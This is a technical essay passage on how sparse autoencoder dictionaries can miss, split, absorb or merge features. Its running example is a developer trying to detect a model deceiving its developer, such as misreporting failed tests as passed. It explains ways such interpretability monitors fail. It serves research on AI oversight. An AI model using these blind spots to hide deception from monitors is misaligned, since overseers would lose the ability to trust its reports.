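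Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, which had 34 million entries, the test found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and none for the other 13 or so. Treating the dictionary as a complete list of what Sonnet knew would therefore lead to the false conclusion that it knew nothing about those boroughs.

The test is a little rough because it looks at five latents on one token, so it can miss a latent that fires weakly or on a different word. But Olah reached a similar conclusion in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) from Claude's knowledge of San Francisco coffee shops, which also had no latents. He put the shortfall at two orders of magnitude or more.

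### The frequency rule

Whether a concept has a latent depends mostly on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single words with few other meanings and estimated each word's frequency by searching text similar to the autoencoders' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

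The cut-off depends on how many latents are in use. Many latents in a large dictionary are dead, which Templeton and colleagues define as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rest are alive. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}}.$$

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Even chance of a latent at about | How many times too rare a once-in-a-billion concept is |
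|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 83 |

The last entry is $1{,}000{,}000{,}000 / 12{,}000{,}000 \approx 83$. A developer would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of a latent for such a concept. If 65% of the latents were again dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. The chance rises gradually with the concept's frequency, so a concept slightly above the cut-off can still be missing.

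Going from about 1 million to 34 million entries multiplied the dictionary's size by 32 but the number of alive latents by only about 11, so a developer who reports only the size overstates the dictionary's reach. A latent that appears dead may also be one that responds to a rare concept. A latent that fired perfectly on a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have a 99% chance of staying silent through 10 million tokens, so a developer who deletes dead latents could delete one that matters.

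Larger dictionaries also need more text. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues thought that they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than it took to train the model.

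### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple explanation. Suppose feature $i$ is either off or on at strength 1, and is on for a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. Without a latent for it, the autoencoder's loss on each of those tokens is 1. With a latent, it is only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

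$$p_i\,(1-\lambda).$$

A dictionary with $N$ latents has the lowest total loss when each of the $N$ most frequent features gets one. If $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens reduces the loss by 0.0009 per token, while a latent for a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens reduces it by a millionth as much.

This assumes that a common feature needs only one latent. A feature with several dimensions, such as the circle some models use for days of the week, can use many more. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. Small gains on a common feature can outweigh the whole gain from a rare one. If a feature is on for 1% of tokens, one more latent for it has to cut the loss on those tokens by only about one part in 11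 million to reduce the total loss as much as a latent for the once-in-a-billion feature would.

In a simulation with one such common feature and otherwise simple ones, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this. When they let the strength of a toy feature vary as well as its position, extra latents soon stopped helping. The Sonnet results are also mildly reassuring, because the cut-off rose in step with the number of alive latents up to 12 million. If most of the new latents had gone to common features, the cut-off would have risen more slowly.

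### Why deception may not follow the rule

The rule comes from words like "uranium", nearly every mention of which can be found with a text search, but no search finds every passage in which somebody misleads somebody else. The estimate would also depend heavily on what counts as deception, since lies in novels are common, lies told by an AI are much rarer, and lies an AI tells the company that built it are rarer still. A developer could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 about the frequency of "deceiving the developer", which is more than the difference between the smallest and largest dictionaries in the table.

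The value of giving a feature its own latent also depends on the feature's strength. The reconstruction loss is a squared error, so leaving out a feature with frequency $p$ and strength $x$ adds about $p\,x^2$ to the loss per token. A feature ten times as strong as another can therefore be 100 times as rare and still affect the loss as much. Features for the names of elements and animals may well have similar strengths, which would explain why the results for the four categories agreed. Nobody has measured the strength of a feature for deceiving the developer.

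Deception is also often a property of a whole answer, but an ordinary autoencoder reads one token at a time. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson trained another autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The most active latents in the ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the averaged one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. The averaged latents identified which of ten turns they came from 74% of the time, against 95% for the ordinary ones, but a language model judge preferred them as a description of the turn 77% of the time. A developer who searched only the ordinary dictionary could have missed the latent for incorrect answers, which is quite close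 to what a search for deception needs.

A latent named after a broad concept may cover only part of it. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to the concepts behind some of the best-known Claude 3 Sonnet latents. The "brain sciences" latent did not activate on most of the passages rated highly relevant to brain science, including one about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system. The latents for transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did no better. Other latents activated on some of the missed passages, so the model seems to represent these topics with families of latents. We can therefore say clearly whether a dictionary has a latent for a narrow concept such as uranium, but perhaps not for a broad one such as deception.

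Another reason for doubt is that the Sonnet autoencoders' training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with people, which is where a model would deceive its developer if it did so. But the latents also fired on images, although the training text had none, and a latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of the subject and on vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues therefore hoped that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger would catch real instances of it, but they called these observations very preliminary.

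They also warned that the lack of a dedicated latent for a concept "does not mean that the reconstructed activations do not contain information about that ...". A dictionary with no latent for New York City could still identify it if the latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" were both active. Information about deception could be spread over several latents in the same way.

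### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

One way to find out whether a dictionary was too small is to train a larger one on the same activations and see what it adds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called SAE stitching, which moves latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves.

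In a two-dimensional example, the activation is $(3, 4)$ and a small dictionary has one latent, which points along $(1, 0)$. If each latent's activation is the component along its direction, the reconstruction is $(3, 0)$ and the squared error is 16. We can now add a latent from a larger dictionary.

- A latent along $(0, 1)$ adds $(0, 4)$, and the error falls to 0. This is a novel latent, which supplies information that the small dictionary lacked.
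- A latent along $(0.96, 0.28)$ has a reading of 4 and adds $(3.84, 1.12)$. The total is $(6.84, 1.12)$ and the error rises to about 23, because both latents now account for the same part of the activation. If the new latent replaces the old one instead, the error is 9. Leask and colleagues call this a reconstruction latent.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort latents by cosine similarity. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold. They compare the decoder's directions ($u_i$ in the earlier notation) rather than the encoder's. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method, explains that training also adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce interference from other features.

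"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes eight dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The researchers added latents from the 1,536-entry dictionary to the 768-entry one. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and the rest tended to make it worse. The researchers then went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings, each time adding the novel latents from the larger dictionary and then swapping in the rest for their similar counterparts in the smaller one. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

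Each of the smaller dictionaries was therefore incomplete, and its errors came partly from missing information. The method can't show that a dictionary is complete, because the largest one can't be tested against a larger one. But a reviewer can ask the developer to double the size of its dictionary. If this produces many novel latents, the original was too small to list everything at that layer, and the developer can check the new latents for anything related to deception.

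Whether a latent counts as "novel" depends on the cosine similarity threshold, though. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after looking at the data, and 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B. Stretching the coordinates would also change which latents count as novel, because it changes cosine similarities.

A larger dictionary isn't always better. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and advise trying several sizes for each task, partly because large dictionaries also split and combine the latents of small ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents in image models with concepts that people had labelled. For one type of autoencoder, the match was best at 512 latents and then declined, while for another it kept improving up to 2,048. These scores subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder,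 because a larger dictionary has more latents that could match a concept by chance. A developer who reports finding a latent for 90% of test concepts should run the same test on an untrained dictionary.

### Seven of 22 safety latents

The dictionaries in the Sonnet study also allow a rough check on safety-related latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, takes 22 such latents that Anthropic had published from the 1-million dictionary and looks for counterparts among those published from the 34-million one. It finds counterparts for 7 of them (32%). "Discussion of biological weapons / warfare" has a clear counterpart, but "Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other" and the latents for spying and surprise attacks have none. The post concludes that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features, so whether it finds a particular important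 one may depend on the random seed.

One reader replied that Anthropic's published list of latents was not exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance that someone with full access to the dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing latents. The post's author agreed this was plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen its list, which included several neat pairs.

The reply seriously weakens the tally. A latent for betrayal could easily be among the 12 million alive latents but not the few that Anthropic chose to show. The matching also relied on short descriptions, and some of the seven matches are loose. For example, "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" is paired with "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". The 32% is best read as a comparison of two published lists. Someone with both dictionaries could settle the question by running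 the same passages about betrayal through each and comparing which latents fire.

### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

Besides checking which latents exist, researchers can examine the reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$, which contains whatever the latents leave out. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers often call this remainder dark matter.

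A good overall score, such as a high share of variance explained, is weak evidence that a dictionary includes a rare feature. Suppose a feature for deceiving the developer makes up a tenth of an activation's squared length when it is active, and is active on one token in a million. Leaving it out would lower the share of variance explained by about 0.00001 percentage points. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance could therefore lack the feature even when one that explains 65% has it.

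Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly, so a developer who responds to a large error by training a bigger dictionary will often find the error on the same tokens.

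The other half of the error, which no linear function of the activation predicts, is harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents per token held fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each half. The one trained on the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear half, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. They suspect that the nonlinear half contains fewer features that the dictionary has not yet learned, in which case larger dictionaries may never capture it.

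A developer with labelled cases of deception can check the dictionary directly by training one probe on the reconstruction and another on the error. If the probe on the error separates honest from deceptive cases and the one on the reconstruction doesn't, the dictionary has dropped the information, and studying its latents won't recover it. Smith and colleagues found a mild version of this when their probes for harmful intent did worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals.

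Without labelled cases, a developer can at least measure how well the model works when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this into a certificate. They first collect every latent that is used on a set of calibration text, then run the model on new text with reconstructions built only from that pool. Apart from a margin for sampling error, their bound is

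$$R(M) \le R(\text{proxy}) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta.$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss in predicting text, in bits per token, and $R(\text{proxy})$ is the loss with the reconstructions in place. The gap $\varepsilon$ is the average size of the change in loss from reconstruction. $\eta$ is how often new text needs a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible change in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The certificate is informative if the right-hand side is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

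At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the terms add up to $6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.17$ bits, well under the limit. At layer 16 they add up to $10.72 + 5.45 + 0.88 = 17.05$ bits, just over it, so no amount of test data would help. Layers 4, 8 and 12 exceed the limit by more, while layers 20 to 28 stay under it. The model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 0.8% of the time with the reconstruction at layer 4, and 67% of the time with it at layer 30. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so the effect of depth doesn't hold across all models. Some of the damage may come from the procedure itself, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents per token regardless of the rule the autoencoder was trained with.

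Failing the certificate gives a reviewer a good reason to reject a search. If a developer searched a dictionary at a layer like layer 4, the latents describe something that barely behaves like the model. Passing is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to do better than a uniform guess and the loss is an average. If leaving out a feature adds 5 bits of loss on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.000005 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say that their certificate covers only the model's predictions, not what any latent means.

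### Training on text rich in the concept

If a concept is too rare for the dictionary to capture, a developer can make it more common in the training text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with what they call specialised sparse autoencoders. They started with a general autoencoder for Gemma 2B with 16,384 latents and a sample of about 9,200 tokens of physics text. They used a retrieval system to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web corpus, then trained the autoencoder further on that text.

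To measure coverage, they listed the ten vocabulary tokens that each latent most strongly promotes, and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered many more of the rare tokens than one given further training on the general corpus. Both were used with the same language model, so the difference came from the autoencoders' training text. This bears on a question that Templeton and colleagues left open. They couldn't tell whether the model's training data or the autoencoders' mattered, because Sonnet and its autoencoders learned from similar text. A commenter on the forum post about the 22 latents described an extreme case, in which an autoencoder trained only on chess data learned only chess features.

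Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the loss so that rare, badly reconstructed examples count for more. In place of the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t L_i}\right).$$

Two examples with losses of 1 and 9 have an average loss of 5, but this formula gives 8.3 when $t = 1$, and a larger $t$ brings the result closer to 9. The resulting latents covered rare concepts better but gave less precise control over individual concepts. That trade-off is reasonable when the main aim of the search is to avoid missing concepts.

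The frequency rule suggests how much enriched text could help. If retrieval raised "deceiving the developer" from one token in a billion to one in 10,000, the concept would appear about 1,400 times in 13.9 million tokens. If the rule still holds in such a small dictionary, 16,384 alive latents would then give the concept a better than even chance of having its own latent. Training a dictionary of that size would take far less compute than training one with a billion latents.

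Muhamed and colleagues suggest their method could be used to detect deception, but they tested it on physics, toxic text and removing gender cues from a classifier of people's professions. Detecting deception would be harder because the retrieved text depends on the starting sample. Given a few articles about dishonest AI, the system will retrieve more articles and stories. A developer who wants a latent for the model's own deception would therefore have to start from transcripts in which the model misleads its developer.

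## Looking for a feature that was split, absorbed or merged

A dictionary can be large enough to cover a concept and still have no latent labelled with it. If the developer in the running example searches the labels for "deceiving the developer" and finds nothing, the concept may be split across several narrow latents (feature splitting) or combined with something else in one latent (merging, also called composition). A general latent may also fail to activate on some cases because more specific latents activate instead (feature absorption). All of these can lower the training loss, so they can occur in a well-trained dictionary.

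### One latent becomes eleven

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. The smallest, with 512 entries, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. Leask and colleagues report that one responded to letters within base64, one to digits and one to encoded plain text. The third was hard to identify because its examples looked like any other base64 until the researchers decoded them and found readable text.

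Splitting also occurred in dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The narrower latents had directions close to the original's.

The larger dictionary may have found finer features in the model, but eleven San Francisco latents are not evidence that the model has eleven San Francisco features. The loss can favour splitting even when there is nothing finer to find. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on artificial data that came from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity penalty up to a fairly high value.

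Split latents can also be unrecognisable. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model represents a yes-or-no fact about the position of the names. The paper reports that the dictionary spread this fact over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme, so searching the labels for "name position" would not have found them. The paper also reports occlusion, in which concepts with slightly larger magnitudes overshadow one that matters for the model's answer.

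### Blue squares and Einstein

Merging follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 in the earlier model of three colours and three shapes. With separate latents, the penalty for a blue square is $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "blue square" latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Some newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their size, and in those, merging means that one latent is active instead of two. A large dictionary may therefore learn the nine combinations instead of the six features.

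The label "blue square" names both of the merged features, but a label for another merged latent might name only one. If a dictionary merged deception with the subject of the deception, it might have one latent for false claims about test results and another for false claims about security. A labeller who saw mostly test results in the first latent's examples could easily call it "software testing".

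Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents with a meta-SAE, a second autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first. They trained 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people and German, along with less expected ones, such as words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

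GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns miss almost half of the variation among them. Shi and colleagues add that the method rebuilds stored directions without testing activations or intervening on the model. The results are good evidence that latents share parts, but weaker evidence that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. A developer could still use the method to search for latents, by finding a meta-latent related to deception and listing every latent that contains it.

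Features can still merge in a smaller dictionary. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, training can reduce reconstruction error by giving correlated features a single latent, which researchers call hedging. For example, one latent might represent both lying and crime fiction.

A specific concept can also disappear into a general one. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for when this becomes the cheaper code. Suppose $k$ specific concepts from one family are active together, and each differs from the family's shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. Leaving out these differences adds $k\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error. Using one latent for the family instead of $k$ specific ones saves $(k-1)\lambda$, if each active latent costs $\lambda$. The family latent is therefore cheaper when

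$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three concepts, the threshold is 0.375 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.06 when $\alpha = 0.2$. If a model represents deceiving its developer in almost the same way as deceiving anyone else, even a small penalty favours a dictionary with a latent for deception in general and none specific to deceiving the developer.

### Why "starts with S" is silent on "short"

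Absorption is harder to notice, because the dictionary contains a latent with the right name. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered it by studying a concept with clear right answers, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name first letters and compared the latents with linear probes trained on the same activations. One latent, from a dictionary of about 16,000, appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81. But on "short", a latent for that word fired instead, although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it.

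This latent carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent. When Shi and colleagues set it to zero, the model's score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the component along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

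The loss function explains why this happens. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The word "sun" gives the activation $h = d_1$, and "short" gives $h = d_1 + d_2$. In the notation used earlier for encoders and decoders, and without the constants, Chanin and colleagues consider a dictionary with

$$e_1 = d_1 - \delta d_2, \quad e_2 = d_2, \quad u_1 = d_1, \quad u_2 = d_2 + \delta d_1.$$

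Here $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "sun", the first latent has activation 1, the second has 0, and the reconstruction is $d_1$, as it should be. On "short", the activations are

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((d_1 - \delta d_2)\cdot(d_1 + d_2)\big) = 1 - \delta, \qquad f_2 = 1,$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = (1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2.$$

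The reconstruction is perfect whatever $\delta$ is, so only the penalty can distinguish these dictionaries. If $p$ is the share of tokens that are "short" and $q$ the share that are other S-words, the average penalty before weighting is

$$q + p\,(2 - \delta).$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent is completely silent on "short".

This version of the penalty leaves out the lengths of the decoder directions. The loss for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries includes them, which changes the penalty to $q + p\,(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2})$. Full absorption then lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1.41, rather than to 1, but it still gives the lowest penalty.

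Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature did not activate on inputs containing both. The setup had no superposition and no shortage of latents, so neither can have caused the effect.

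Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent sometimes fired weakly when both features were present, at 0.22 instead of 1, and did not fire when the general feature was slightly weaker. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, at 0.67. A developer who counts a latent as active only above a threshold could miss these cases too.

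In real dictionaries, the researchers measured the absorption rate as a fraction of the tokens whose first letter the probe correctly identifies. They counted a token when every latent for its first letter was inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including those for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

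Chanin and colleagues consider these rates underestimates because they leave out cases where several latents absorb the feature or the general latent fires weakly. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. The rates depend on three hand-set thresholds, have no estimate of false positives and cover only one spelling task. Nobody has measured an absorption rate for deception, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the rate for spelling.

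Absorption is still a worry in the running example. The dictionary might have a latent called "deceiving the developer" that fires on every example in its dashboard. But if the dictionary also has a latent for claiming that a failed test passed, that latent may have absorbed those cases. The developer's log would then stay blank when the model misreported its tests, and the latent that did fire might have a label like "test status".

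### Why a dictionary cannot keep both "dog" and "labrador"

The calculation above compares dictionaries within one family, so it does not show whether the best possible dictionary would absorb features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, answers this for an idealised dictionary not constrained by an encoder. The main result is a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must satisfy.

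Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of two latents. On the tokens where one latent is off, we record the other latent's activations, measured from its average and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. An optimal dictionary can contain both latents as separate entries only if $-\cos\theta$ lies within the range of these recorded values. Two independent latents easily meet this condition, because each varies widely while the other is off. But all labradors are dogs, so whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too. The recorded values are then all −1, which forces $\cos\theta = 1$. The two latents would have to point in the same direction, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both as separate entries.

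A dictionary can represent dogs without having a single latent that activates on all of them. In splitting, it replaces the "dog" latent with one latent per breed. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

Making the dictionary larger will not end the splitting. If two latents with different directions reconstruct an activation, a single latent pointing in the activation's direction can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller sparsity penalty. With unlimited latents, a dictionary would have one for every distinct direction in its data.

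Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 frequently active latents, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and tended to involve hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words fired on French text whenever a certain grammatical latent did. Developers can run this check on their test transcripts with little compute, and violations would suggest that the dictionary fits those transcripts poorly. Passing would be weaker evidence of a good fit, because the condition is necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient.

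The theory also suggests that a general "deception" latent is a poor backup for a developer who doubts the "deceiving the developer" latent. Every case of deceiving the developer is a case of deception, just as every labrador is a dog. If the dictionary has a latent for the specific case, the general latent probably won't activate on that case.

### Testing latents on new text

A latent's strongest examples don't show where it fails to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for these failures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate it and had the model write ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini never sees a label for the latent, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

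In a dictionary of about 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated measure of interpretability. Only 82 of these (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer, but a reader could not have identified them from their labels or examples.

To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's known examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% for passages that did activate the latent. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the quality of the passages.

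Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with 1 million. Absorption, which Tian and colleagues call a special case of poor sensitivity, is one likely cause.

A developer should run this test on any latent that a safety argument relies on, but it may not be possible for the most important one. The researchers needed 15 activating passages from 2 million tokens for each latent, and also dropped latents that stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries. A latent for deceiving the developer would probably be too rare to pass. Even if it passed, new passages modelled on news stories would not test it on the model's own conduct.

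### What a label search would see

Suppose that the dictionary has split deception evenly over eleven latents, as it split San Francisco, and that one of them fires on each occurrence. The developer searches the labels and recognises three. The search then covers

$$\frac{3}{11} \approx 27\%$$

of occurrences. The other eight latents fire as they should, but the developer isn't watching them.

A 27% chance of detection would be tolerable if occurrences were independent. Over ten occurrences, the developer would have a 96% chance ($1 - (8/11)^{10}$) of detecting at least one. But split latents usually divide a concept by kind. If the tests all involve coding, and the latent for deception about code is among the eight unrecognised ones, the developer will detect nothing, however many occurrences there are. The even split is also a simplification, because the three recognisable latents could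 cover most of the deception in novels and almost none in status reports.

Better labels would help, but people can find convincing labels even for random directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. One coordinate appeared to have three incompatible meanings, depending on which dataset the sentences came from.

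Automated scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from its description, have a similar weakness. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, an ordinary dictionary scored 0.90, and one whose directions stayed at their random starting values scored 0.87. So a developer who reports high scores for the labels has not shown that the latents match the model's features.

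### Training a dictionary to keep its general latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training so that absorption no longer pays. Their autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors:

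$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents.

In the spelling example, suppose that the smallest dictionary includes "starts with S" but not "short". It can then reconstruct only $(1-\delta)\,d_1$ on the word "short", with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) now doubles the error from 1 to 2, so minimizing reconstruction error favors keeping the general latent active.

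On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared this method with BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. Both dictionaries averaged 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

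In a small model trained on children's stories, for example, a standard dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the female-words latent did not fire on it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had one for "Lily", but its female-words latent still fired on the name.

This is a large gain for a small loss in reconstruction, and a developer who plans to rely on a general latent has a good reason to accept that loss. But the smaller dictionaries protect their latents only from latents added later. The training loss does not stop one of the last 34,816 latents from absorbing another, and a rare concept such as deceiving the developer would probably be among them, along with its more specific variants. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with size in Matryoshka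 dictionaries too. Shi and colleagues point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary is not evidence that the model uses it. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method also does not guarantee that another training run will produce the same useful latents.

Newer autoencoder designs are meant to reduce splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes both to penalties that treat each activation separately, and adds a term that rewards consistency across samples. It reports much less splitting and absorption, with reconstruction that is no worse. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy of features into the autoencoder.

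### Monitoring the whole family

Some researchers would say that splitting needs no repair. Chanin and colleagues call ordinary splitting "not necessarily problematic", because the narrower latents are still easy to identify. In one dictionary, words starting with L had two latents, one for the capital letter and one for lower case. Monitoring both catches all the words a single latent would and also shows the letter's case. Together, the three base64 latents likewise seemed to cover everything that had activated the original one. By this argument, a developer who raises an alarm when any of the eleven deception latents fires detects as much deception as with a single latent. The main drawback is more false alarms. If each latent fires wrongly on 0.1% of harmless answers, eleven could flag up to 1.1%.

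The argument is sound as long as the developer can find the whole family. Split latents often point in similar directions, so cosine similarity is a natural way to look for them, though not always a reliable one. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on Llama-3.1-8B in which cosine similarity failed to separate the groups of latents for colours, days and temperatures, while statistics on which latents fire together succeeded. Tian and colleagues suggest testing the sensitivity of whole groups, which would show whether a proposed family has gaps.

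Absorption is a more serious problem for family monitoring. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so a search for close neighbours would probably miss it. The latent's label would not help either, because it describes a word rather than a letter. The family of "starts with S" could include a latent for every common S-word, and an alarm on all of them would flag many latents that mainly represent something else.

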